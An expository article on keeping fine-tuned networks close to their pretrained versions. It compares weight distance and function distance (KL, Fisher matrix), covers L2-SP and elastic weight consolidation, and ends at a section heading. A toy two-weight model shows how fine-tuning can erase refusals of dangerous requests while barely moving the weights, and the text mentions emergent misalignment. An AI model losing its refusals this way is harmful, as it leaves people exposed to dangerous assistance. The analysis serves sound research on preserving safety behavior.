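# Regularizing fine-tuning toward pretrained weights, and the gap between weight distance and function distance

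## Two ways to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further so that it does something new. Developers fine-tune general text predictors into assistants, and their customers often fine-tune those assistants again for a narrower job. The extra training rarely changes only what the developer intended. A model that learns a company's house style may also get worse at arithmetic (researchers call such losses forgetting) or begin to answer requests that it used to refuse. One way to limit these side effects is to keep the tuned network close to the original. "Close" can mean that the numbers inside the network have changed little, or that its outputs have changed little. A network can easily be close in one sense and far in the other.

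### Weights, fine-tuning and penalties

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adds up the results along with an adjustable constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The term "weights" usually covers the biases too. Together, in one long list, they form the weight vector, a point in a space with one dimension per weight. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights.

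Training searches that space for a point with low loss, where the loss measures how badly the model's outputs match the desired ones. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then refines the model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with answers and trains the model to reproduce each answer by raising the probability of each successive token. Reinforcement learning instead uses rewards for outputs. Training is on-policy when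 those outputs are fresh samples from the model being trained.

The starting model, or reference model, is the frozen copy of the network from before fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write full fine-tuning as a move from the pretrained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights. Storing a separate ΔΦ for each task takes a lot of space, so they proposed an update with far fewer trained numbers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ that it adapts and adds to it a product BA of two thin matrices. A matrix with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns holds about 151 million numbers. If B has only two columns and A only two rows, LoRA trains about 49,000 numbers instead. That inner dimension, two in this case, is the rank, the number of independent directions that the update can use. B begins at zero, so training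 begins at the starting model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3. But a low rank does not keep the model close to its starting weights, because LoRA on its own does not limit how large the entries of A and B can grow.

A penalty term does put a price on distance. It is an extra quantity in the loss, so that training minimizes

task loss + λ × penalty

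where the number λ sets the exchange rate between learning the task and avoiding the penalty. Ordinary weight decay uses the squared length of the weight vector as the penalty, which pulls every weight toward zero. L2-SP (SP for "starting point") measures from the starting weights w₀ instead, with the penalty ½‖w − w₀‖². A developer can also leave the weights free and penalize change in the outputs, as is common in preference tuning, the training of chatbots on human judgments of their answers.

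The dispositions that developers most want to preserve are often harder to measure than test performance. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including untested ones. Bengio and colleagues use a similar term when they define alignment as a model's "propensity" to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Capabilities are the tasks a model can perform and how well it can perform them. Declining one request for a bomb recipe is a behavior, but a model with a disposition to decline would also tend to refuse the same request in Swahili, in the middle of a chemistry lesson, or in a form that no tester has thought of. Fine-tuning can also shift dispositions that seem unrelated to the training data. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed answers develops broadly harmful behavior.

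### A model with two weights

Two weights are enough to pull the distances apart. Take a model whose only decision is whether to refuse a dangerous request, and let it refuse with probability

P(refuse) = sigmoid(50·w1 + w2)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Call the sum in the parentheses the refusal score. The starting weights are (0.1, 0), which gives a score of 5, so the starting model refuses 99.3% of the time.

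If fine-tuning lowers w2 by 0.2, the score drops from 5 to 4.8 and the model still refuses 99.2% of the time. If it lowers w1 by the same amount instead, the score drops to −5 and the model refuses 0.7% of the time.

Weight distance is the size of the difference between two weight vectors, by default the Euclidean or L2 norm: square the change in each weight, add the squares, take the square root. It comes to 0.2 for both moves. The L2-SP penalty is 0.02 for both. No choice of λ can make the penalty tell them apart, because λ multiplies the same number each time. (Weight decay does worse here. Its pull is toward w = (0, 0), where the model refuses half the time.)

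The factor of 50 represents a kind of difference found in real networks, where each weight multiplies the activity of some unit, and units differ a great deal in how active they are and in how much the later layers amplify them. Weights also have no single correct scale, so the weight distance between two models depends on how someone chose to write the models down. If we define u = 50·w1, the same model becomes sigmoid(u + w2), but the move that wrecked its refusals now has length 10, while the harmless one still has length 0.2.

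An L2 penalty can even favor the dangerous direction. If the fine-tuning data is full of compliant answers, it might push the refusal score down by ten. Producing that drop by changing only w2 takes a move of length 10 and incurs a penalty of 50, while changing only w1 takes a move of length 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.02. The change with the smallest penalty is almost entirely in w1, with a change of −0.004 in w2. Plain gradient descent already moves in that direction because the slope along w1 is fifty times as steep, and in this model the L2 penalty shortens the move without changing its direction.

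Weight distance still gives a kind of guarantee, because the refusal score cannot change by more than about 50 times the distance. A model that stays within 0.004 of its start therefore keeps refusing about 99.2% of the time, whichever way it moves. This factor is a Lipschitz constant, and some theoretical analyses use one to turn a bound on weights into a bound on outputs. However, the steepest direction sets the limit for all the others, so the limit is stricter than necessary for w2, which could have moved fifty times as far with no more harm.

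### Measuring the outputs instead

Function distance is how much the outputs of two networks differ, averaged over a stated set of inputs. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) run both networks on the same inputs, square the difference between their outputs, and average. This takes little compute, since a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance to within a few percent for the image classifiers they studied. In *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023) leave open how to compare two outputs, but suggest Euclidean distance for networks that predict quantities and KL divergence for networks that predict probabilities, which include language models.

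KL divergence, after Kullback and Leibler, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from P, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and has no upper limit. It is infinite if Q gives probability zero to an output that P sometimes produces.

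For fine-tuning, forward KL is KL(starting model ‖ tuned model). The drop in w1 lowers the probability of refusing from 0.9933 to 0.0067, a log ratio of exactly 5. The probability of complying rises from 0.0067 to 0.9933, a log ratio of −5. The forward KL is therefore 0.9933 × 5 − 0.0067 × 5, or 4.93 nats. For the drop in w2 it is 0.00014 nats, about 35,000 times smaller, even though both drops move the weights the same distance.

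Reverse KL is KL(tuned model ‖ starting model), and it averages over what the tuned model does. For the drop of 0.2 in w1 it also equals 4.93, but only because the tuned model complies as often as the starting model refused. If w1 drops by only 0.1, the tuned model refuses half the time, and the forward KL is 0.65 nats while the reverse is 1.81. The tuned model now often complies, which the starting model almost never did, and reverse KL weights that new behavior by how often the tuned model shows it. Forward KL weights it by how often the starting model did, so it rises steeply only once the tuned model has nearly stopped doing something the starting model used to do. A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate forward KL from the starting model's samples and reverse KL from the tuned model's.

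The terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are also used to describe training objectives. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes SFT as minimizing forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimizing reverse KL, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the same convention. These divergences compare the model being trained with the optimal policy for the new task. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point compares it with the model before fine-tuning, so an argument about forward KL in one sense does not carry over to the other.

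Function distance also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. In the two-weight model, the 50 can represent how strongly a request shows signs of danger. For a borderline request that shows none, the 50 becomes 0, so the refusal score is just w2 and the starting model refuses half the time. Lowering w1 by 0.2 now has no effect, while lowering w2 by 0.2, previously the harmless change, reduces refusals from 50% to 45%, a forward KL of 0.005 nats.

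How far a model's function appears to move depends on the inputs used to measure it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, moved a trained digit classifier a limited distance in weight space and found that its accuracy could stay high on the kind of data it had trained on while falling sharply on a related kind. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, relate forgetting to KL divergence measured on the new task's inputs, though they could have chosen other inputs. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, restrict the definition itself to particular inputs, treating a classifier's "function" as the list of its outputs on a finite set of examples.

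Function distance is measured on a chosen set of inputs, but a disposition by definition extends to inputs outside that set, so the measurement can't fully show whether fine-tuning preserved it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of the ways weights can change without effect, describes changes that keep a network's outputs fixed on a chosen batch of data, with no guarantee for other data. A function distance of zero on a thousand prompts is good evidence about similar prompts, but it doesn't show how similar a prompt must be for that evidence to apply.

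### The Fisher matrix, and where the local formula fails

For small moves there is a formula that connects the two distances. It uses the Fisher information matrix F, which records how strongly a small change of weights in each direction alters the output distribution on given inputs. To build it, take the gradient of the log-probability of an output with respect to the weights, multiply that gradient by its own transpose to get a square matrix, and average over the inputs and over outputs drawn from the model itself. With Δ for the vector of weight changes, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the relation as

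KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

plus terms of third order and higher in Δ. The approximation is the same for forward and reverse KL, so the asymmetry between them fades as the move shrinks.

We can work out F by hand for the two-weight model. Let p be the probability of refusing. The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)·(50, 1) for a refusal and −p·(50, 1) for a compliant answer. Averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself over the two outcomes gives p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (2500, 50) and (50, 1). At the start, p(1 − p) is 0.00665, so the diagonal entries of F are 16.6 for w1 and 0.0066 for w2. The formula then gives 0.00013 nats for lowering w2 by 0.2, close to the true 0.00014.

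Replacing F with the identity matrix turns the right-hand side into ½‖Δ‖², which is the L2-SP penalty. An L2 penalty would therefore equal a local KL penalty if every weight mattered equally and no two weights interacted. Neither condition holds even in a model with two weights, where one diagonal entry of F is 2,500 times the other. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) makes the same point about statistical models in general, that the parameter vector is not the quantity of interest and the distance between the distributions is a better measure.

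Elastic weight consolidation, a method against forgetting that Benjamin and colleagues use as a comparison, is partway between the two measures. It keeps only the diagonal of F, so the penalty is ½ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)², with a separate coefficient Fᵢ for each weight. This accounts for steep directions but still ignores how weights offset each other. If w1 rises by 0.02 and w2 falls by 1, the refusal score stays at exactly 5. The full matrix gives zero for this move, while the diagonal version gives 0.0066.

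| Change to the starting weights | Weight distance | Refusal rate after | Forward KL (nats) | ½ Δᵀ F Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2 down 0.2 | 0.2 | 99.2% | 0.00014 | 0.00013 |
| w1 down 0.004 | 0.004 | 99.2% | 0.00014 | 0.00013 |
| w1 down 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.083 |
| w1 down 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7% | 4.93 | 0.33 |
| w1 up 0.02, w2 down 1 | 1.0 | 99.3% | 0 | 0 |

The formula is inaccurate for the drop of 0.2 in w1. It gives 0.33 nats, but the true value is 4.93, about fifteen times as large. The error arises because the formula uses the sensitivity at the starting point for the whole change, while the sigmoid's slope varies along the way. At a score of 5 the curve is nearly flat, and p(1 − p) is 0.0066. As the score falls to −5, it passes through zero, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, about 38 times as large.

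The formula's error grows as the starting model gets more confident. If w1 starts at 0.2, the model refuses 99.995% of the time. The same drop of 0.2 leaves it refusing half the time. The forward KL is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 0.0023, which is too low by a factor of about 300. A penalty based on the Fisher matrix at the start is thus weakest for the behavior the model shows most reliably, which may well be what its developer cares about most.

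Deep networks have many more nonlinearities than a single sigmoid. Dhawan and colleagues tested second-order approximations on networks that learned several tasks in sequence, and found cases in which even the exact, full matrix did poorly at preserving earlier tasks. They attributed this to the approximation itself, which amounts to treating the network as linear in its weights.

They also warn about a common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the training data instead of outputs drawn from the model. In the two-weight model, if every label in the data is "refuse", the factor p(1 − p) becomes (1 − p)², and the matrix is 148 times too small. If every label is "comply", the matrix is 148 times too large.

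### Moving far and changing nothing

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure, in which a move five times as long as the one that destroyed refusals of dangerous requests has no effect on them. The longer move does lower refusals of the borderline request from 50% to 27%. Large networks also allow long moves that change no output on any input.

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its function is to swap two hidden units (units between input and output) in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The function stays the same because the layer's contribution to the next layer is a sum over its units, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. For example, the network f(x) = 1·ReLU(3x) + 2·ReLU(−x) has the weight vector (3, 1, −1, 2), which lists each hidden unit's incoming weight and then its outgoing one. Swapping the two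 units gives (−1, 2, 3, 1), which is a distance of 5.8 from the original. A network with all its weights at zero is only 3.9 from the original, even though it outputs zero for every input.

A layer of d hidden units has d! equivalent orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. For ten units, that is about 3.6 million. The orderings are equivalent for any activation function, as long as all the units in the layer use the same one.

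Rescaling depends on a more specific property of the activation function. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the network's function (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). Since α can take any positive value, each network lies on a continuous, unbounded curve of networks that compute the same function. Sigmoid and tanh don't scale this way, though Zhao and colleagues point out that tanh allows sign flips instead.

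Transformers, the design behind current language models, have symmetries of their own. Their attention layers compare tokens using the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse leaves the product unchanged. Swapping whole attention heads, the parallel copies of this mechanism within a layer, also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

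Swaps probably matter little for fine-tuning, which starts from the reference weights and takes small steps, so it is unlikely to end up at a reshuffled copy of the same network. They matter more when comparing two networks from separate training runs. The task loss also does not push a network along a rescaling curve, because the loss is constant there and its gradient has no component in that direction.

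Rescaling does matter for the penalty, because it changes how much a given weight distance affects the outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that rescaling can make the loss around a trained ReLU network curve arbitrarily steeply without changing its outputs. They were arguing against the theory that networks in flat regions of the loss generalize better, but the construction also applies to L2-SP. For example, a unit that computes a·ReLU(w·x) with w = 1 and a = 1 gives the same outputs as a copy with w = 10 and a = 0.1. Lowering a by 0.1 in each gives the same weight distance and the same penalty, but the original loses a tenth of its output and the copy loses all of it. Two developers could therefore start from models that behave identically, fine-tune on the same data with the same λ, and end up with models that behave differently.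 *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the proper setting for local analysis is a space in which all equivalent weight vectors count as one point. Unlike Euclidean distance between weight vectors, KL divergence already treats them this way, since it depends on the weights only through the outputs.

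## The L2-SP penalty on image classifiers

By 2018 the standard way to build an image classifier from a few thousand photographs was to take a network already trained on a million, replace its last layer, and keep training, usually with weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that weight decay works against the reason for using a pretrained network. Pulling the weights toward zero makes sense when a network starts from small random numbers, because it discourages memorizing the training set. But a pretrained network's weights already pick out useful features of images, and weight decay pulls the network away from those weights. Starting at the pretrained weights and stopping early gave some bias toward them, but the recipe had no other way to keep what the network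 had learned. The paper proposed replacing weight decay with L2-SP.

### The formula and its variants

A classifier for 120 dog breeds can't reuse the last layer of a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, so part of the tuned network has no starting weights to return to. L2-SP therefore has two terms:

penalty = (α/2)‖w_shared − w₀‖² + (β/2)‖w_new‖²

The first term covers every weight the tuned network inherits from the starting model. The second is ordinary weight decay on the new layer. The two strengths α and β replace the single λ used earlier. Li and colleagues chose both by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the ones that did best on held-out images from the new task. The best β was always 0.01, while the best α varied. The penalty added less than 1% to the computation in each training step.

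They also tried other ways of measuring the distance. L1-SP replaces the squares in the first term with absolute values. The pull of a squared penalty fades as a weight nears its starting value, so it rarely leaves a weight exactly there. An absolute-value penalty pulls equally hard at any distance, so it can hold some weights at their starting values while others change. Group-Lasso-SP groups all the weights that feed one channel, so that a whole feature detector either stays fixed or is free to change. L2-SP-Fisher multiplies each squared change by the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, computed on images from the original task.

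The two freezing penalties did rather poorly, and in one setting both gave lower accuracy than weight decay. Li and colleagues attributed this to the optimizer, because the gradient of these penalties jumps exactly where fine-tuning begins and stochastic gradient descent handles such jumps badly. They smoothed out the jump, but some instability remained, so the poor results may reflect the training method more than the idea of freezing.

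### A prior centered on the starting weights

L2-SP also has a Bayesian interpretation. Before seeing any data from the new task, we assume that each weight has a Gaussian prior centered on its starting value, with variance σ². The negative logarithm of this prior is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The most probable weights given the data minimize the sum of this term and the negative log-likelihood, which is the L2-SP objective with α = 1/σ². If the task loss is an average over n examples instead of a sum, α becomes 1/(nσ²), so the same prior has less influence as n grows.

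Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, describe several methods as Gaussian priors on the weights. Weight decay centers the Gaussian on zero, and L2-SP centers it on the pretrained weights. A more elaborate prior also learns from the original task how much each weight can vary and which weights vary together. Harvey and colleagues trace L2-SP, which gives every weight the same variance, to a 2006 paper by Chelba and Acero, who adapted a program that restores capital letters to text.

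Li and colleagues cite the same paper, along with work from 2007 to 2014 that pulled support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) toward ones trained on related tasks. Those methods kept the features fixed and adjusted only the rule for classifying them. L2-SP instead pulls the weights that compute the features toward their pretrained values, while the network learns the classification rule from scratch. Li and colleagues also cite Stein shrinkage, an earlier result from statistics that pulling raw estimates toward a reference point makes them more accurate on average, and that a reference close to the truth helps most. They admit the analogy is loose, since a deep network has no "true" weights to be close to.

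### How far a weight travels

An appendix to the 2018 paper works out where the penalty leaves the weights, on the simplifying assumption that the new task's loss is quadratic. For a single weight, let w* be the value that is best for the new task and let the loss near it be ½h(w − w*)². The curvature h measures how much the new task suffers when the weight is off by a given amount. Adding the penalty ½α(w − w₀)² and setting the slope of the total to zero gives

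h(w − w*) + α(w − w₀) = 0

which rearranges to

w − w₀ = h/(h + α) · (w* − w₀)

The weight moves a fraction h/(h + α) of the way from its starting value to the new optimum. With α = 1, it moves 91% of the way if h is 10 and 9% of the way if h is 0.1. In a network with many weights, the same formula holds along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss.

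Weight decay instead puts the weight at h/(h + α) · w*. The difference is largest when h is small, meaning that changing the weight has little effect on the new task's loss. If h is 0.1, α is 1, and the starting value and the new optimum are both 5, L2-SP leaves the weight at 5, while weight decay, given enough training, shrinks it to about 0.45.

Both h and w* describe the new task, and the formula contains no term for the old one. L2-SP therefore keeps weights close to their pretrained values in directions that barely affect the new task, whether or not the old behavior depends on those directions. If a direction strongly affects the new task and the old behavior also depends on it, the weight still moves 91% of the way to w*. A larger α reduces this movement, but also reduces movement in every other direction.

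### What the 2018 experiments measured

The experiments used ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers. One copy was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, and another on Places365, a collection of scenes. The new tasks were MIT Indoors 67 (indoor scenes, 80 training images per class), Stanford Dogs 120 (dog breeds, 100 per class) and Caltech 256 (general objects, 30 or 60 per class). Fine-tuning lasted 9,000 steps with 64 images per step.

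Li and colleagues then repeated the best setting of each method five times. All five runs used the same images and the same starting model, so they differed only in the randomness of training and the initial values of the new layer. The standard deviation across runs was at most half a percentage point, but it doesn't include the variation that comes from which images are chosen for a small training set.

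The L2-SP paper also measured how much accuracy the fine-tuned networks had lost on their original task. Each network's new last layer was replaced with the original one, and the network was tested on that task without retraining. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained models scored 54.7% on Places365 and 76.7% on ImageNet.

| New task (starting model) | Accuracy on new task: weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP-Fisher | Points lost on old task: weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP-Fisher |
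|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors (Places365) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dogs (ImageNet) | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech, 30 per class (ImageNet) | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech, 60 per class (ImageNet) | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

L2-SP was more accurate than weight decay on every new task, by 1.1 to 4.6 points. On Caltech, the gain was smaller with 60 images per class than with 30, as one would expect of a prior. L2-SP was also more accurate when the starting model was a poor match for the new task, such as a scene classifier retrained on dogs.

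The drop in accuracy on the old task is more relevant to forgetting, and there the gap between the two penalties is much wider. After training on Indoors, the network's accuracy on Places365 fell from 54.7% to 30.6% with weight decay, but only to 49.4% with L2-SP. This test is strict in one respect. It reuses the original last layer, so a network that still computed the same features but had shuffled them among its units would fail. The comparison also has no run without a penalty, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point loss came from the new task and how much from weight decay.

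Measurements of activity inside the networks are consistent with the accuracy figures. For each unit, Li and colleagues measured how well its activity before fine-tuning predicted its activity afterwards, using R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit. With L2-SP, the values were close to 1 in the first layers and still around 0.6 in the deepest ones. With weight decay, even the first layers showed important changes.

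Freezing the early layers is a simpler way to preserve them. This considerably improved fine-tuning with weight decay, but regardless of how many layers were frozen, it did no better than plain L2-SP with every layer trainable.

### Elastic weight consolidation, and why Fisher weighting did not help

Li and colleagues expected the Fisher version to perform best. It comes from elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues designed for networks that learn tasks in sequence and must keep performing well on all of them (*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, 2016).

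The derivation of the Fisher-weighted penalty starts from Bayes' rule. If a network learns task A and then task B, the posterior distribution over weights after A contains all the information learned from A and serves as the prior for B. The exact posterior is intractable for a large network, so the derivation approximates it with a Gaussian centered on the weights learned for A, using the diagonal of the Fisher matrix as the precision (one over the variance) of each weight. The negative logarithm of this Gaussian gives the penalty. L2-SP assumes the same kind of Gaussian, but with equal precision for every weight.

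In the one-weight formula, Fisher weighting replaces α with αF, where F is the weight's importance to the old task. The fraction of the distance traveled becomes h/(h + αF). With α = 1:

| Curvature of new task, h | Importance to old task, F | Distance traveled with L2-SP | With Fisher weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9% | 91% |

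L2-SP gets the first row wrong if the aim is to keep the old behavior. In the last row, it penalizes changes to a weight that the old task doesn't need.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation, their Fisher-weighted penalty, on handwritten digits. A network learned to read digits with their pixels scrambled in one fixed way, then in a second, then in a third. With an equal penalty on every weight, it forgot the first task much less than with no penalty, but could not learn the second properly. With Fisher weighting, it remembered the first task and learned the second. In another experiment, a network learned ten Atari games in turn, with each game's score capped at 1 for human-level play. Ordinary training never got the total above 1. With elastic weight consolidation, the network could play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks. Loke, Quadri and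 colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiment and added a version with rotated digits. They again found much less forgetting than with ordinary training, but the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

Penalizing all weights equally blocked learning in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' 2016 experiments but improved it in Li and colleagues' 2018 experiments, probably because the tasks differed. Scrambling the pixels in a new way makes the first layer's old weights nearly useless, whereas a network trained on ImageNet needs few new features to tell dog breeds apart. Li and colleagues also chose α to maximize accuracy on the new task, while Kirkpatrick and colleagues needed a penalty strong enough to preserve accuracy on the old one.

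Li and colleagues also use that difference in aims to explain why the Fisher version didn't raise accuracy. The Fisher matrix shows which weights matter for classifying ImageNet photographs, but a test on dog breeds doesn't measure whether the model can still do that. The Fisher version did beat L2-SP on the old task, but only by 0.4 to 0.6 points, whereas L2-SP beat weight decay by 9 to 19. Most of the benefit came from penalizing distance from the pretrained weights instead of from zero, and little came from penalizing some weights more than others. The comparison might look different if they had tuned α for retention.

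Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found a flaw in the importance estimates. They took a network trained on a single Atari game and added random noise to its weights only in directions where the Fisher matrix predicted no effect on the output. The score still fell as much as it did with noise scaled to each weight's estimated importance. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

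### Later tests of the accuracy gain

Stanford Dogs consists of ImageNet images, and at least 200 of Caltech's categories are also in ImageNet. In *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020), Hao Li (not the Xuhong Li of L2-SP), Chaudhari and colleagues suspected that L2-SP owed its success to such close matches. They searched the same training settings for weight decay and L2-SP, and added four datasets. On Dogs, L2-SP still cut the error from 16.8% to 13.9%. On birds, cars and flowers it helped by half a point or less, and on aircraft it was 0.3 points worse. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) uses L2-SP in the lower layers and ordinary weight decay in the upper ones, so that the upper layers can specialize. For most penalty strengths, this combination was best on every dataset except Caltech.

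But similarity can't be the whole explanation. When Harvey and colleagues compared the two penalties on the same aircraft dataset with only ten images per class, L2-SP raised accuracy from 40.6% to 51.3%, the largest gain in their study. With 50 images per class, closer to the 2020 comparison's 67 or so, the gain was 0.2 points. The amount of data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the kind. With a single image per class, L2-SP lowered accuracy on pet breeds from 17.3% to 7.0%.

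Harvey and colleagues had set out to build on *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2022), whose method learns both the center and the shape of the prior from the original task. That paper reported a large advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 64% accuracy in its tests on a small version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset. When Harvey and colleagues tuned ordinary fine-tuning more carefully, it reached 81%, compared with 82% for L2-SP and 83.5% for the learned prior. The advantage of the learned shape was not consistent across datasets.

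Li, Chaudhari and colleagues also questioned why L2-SP works when it does. ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales the input to each unit to a standard mean and variance. Multiplying all the weights before a normalization by the same number doesn't change the output, so weight decay can shrink them without erasing the pretrained features. But shrinking the weights makes each later training update larger relative to them, which may be what damages those features. L2-SP avoids this by keeping the weights near their original size, but a lower learning rate might do the same. On Dogs, the distance from the starting weights grew a lot early in training even with the best L2-SP settings, which suggests that closeness itself was not responsible for the benefit.

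### Hard limits and selective decay

A distance penalty still lets the weights move far from their starting values if this improves performance on the new task enough. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, set a hard limit instead. After each training step, they measure how far each layer has moved from its starting weights. If the distance exceeds a radius γ, they scale the layer's total change back to length γ; otherwise, they leave the weights as they are.

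Across seven datasets with ResNet-101, this projection ranked above L2-SP on average, even when both used Euclidean distance. On aircraft, accuracy was 52% without regularization, 60% with L2-SP and 70% with projection. On Caltech, L2-SP was slightly better. Gouk and colleagues got the best average rank with a different distance, the largest sum of absolute changes in any row of a weight matrix. Constraining this distance limits how much the input to any one unit can change. They also proved bounds on the error on new images that tighten as the allowed distance shrinks, but the bounds they calculated for a trained network were too loose to guarantee anything useful.

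In *T-GD* (2020), Jeon, Bang and colleagues used L2-SP in detectors of AI-generated faces that had to recognize a new image generator without forgetting the previous one. The better the starting model already did on the new images, the stronger they made the penalty. In the worst case for ordinary fine-tuning, a detector's score on its original generator fell from 99.99% to 47%, where 50% is chance. With their method, it fell to 98%. They also changed the training images and the normalization layers, so the improvement can't be attributed to L2-SP alone.

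Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, criticized L2-SP for pulling on every layer at every step. Their method, selective projection decay, checks at each step whether the new task's gradient would move a layer away from its pretrained weights or back toward them. If the gradient would move the layer away, the method leaves it alone. If the gradient would move it back, momentum from earlier steps has probably carried the layer too far, so the method pulls it back. At the default strength, the pull returns the layer to the distance from its pretrained weights that it had one step earlier.

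They compared the two methods on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, by fine-tuning it on clip art and then testing it on photographs, sketches, doodles and paintings as well. As they strengthened L2-SP, the distance from the starting weights fell from 0.59 to 0.24, but accuracy on the other four kinds of image stayed at about 41%. Even stronger settings lowered it. With selective decay, accuracy rose steadily as the distance shrank. At one setting of each method, both networks ended up 0.34 from the start:

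| Method | Weight distance | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on the other four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| Selective projection decay | 0.34 | 80.7% | 45.3% |

Two networks equally far from the same starting model differed by four points on images that neither had seen in fine-tuning. L2-SP did much better in a test on labeling the parts of a scene, where it raised the average score on corrupted images from 44.0 to 56.7. Selective decay reached 60.1 in the same test.

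### Language models

Full L2-SP is awkward for a large language model because it requires a second copy of the weights in memory. For a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the copy takes 14 gigabytes. LoRA needs no second copy, because pulling the trained update toward zero pulls the model toward its pretrained weights. Tian and colleagues therefore treat L2-SP under LoRA as equivalent to ordinary weight decay. The two are closely related but not identical, since weight decay acts on LoRA's two thin matrices separately and not on their product.

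In recent research on forgetting in language models, the explicit penalty is one option among several. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) lists penalties that keep a model near its pretrained version as one of four families of methods, but instead proposes undoing selected weight changes after fine-tuning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) relies on replay, which mixes pretraining data into the new training, and shows on a small network that a KL penalty on old data can preserve the old predictions while the network fits the new data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that developers often don't have the original data to replay. Its method adjusts the learning rate to the loss, so that early steps, when the model is still far from fitting the new data, do less damage.

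Protecting some weights more than others has held up better than anchoring them all uniformly. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models during training to find out where forgetting happens. They traced it mainly to the output embeddings, the rows of weights that set how likely the model is to produce each token, of tokens that rarely occur in the new text. In the seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion weights, changing how the optimizer treats those rows removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without slowing learning of the new material. But editing the rows after training recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost.

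## Weight distance and function distance measured in the same training runs

L2-SP limits how far the weights move, in the hope that the network's behavior will change little. In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues tested how good a proxy weight distance is for function distance by measuring both throughout the same training runs. The ratio between the two changed during training, and on one time scale, one distance grew while the other shrank for most of the run.

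### Both distances along one run

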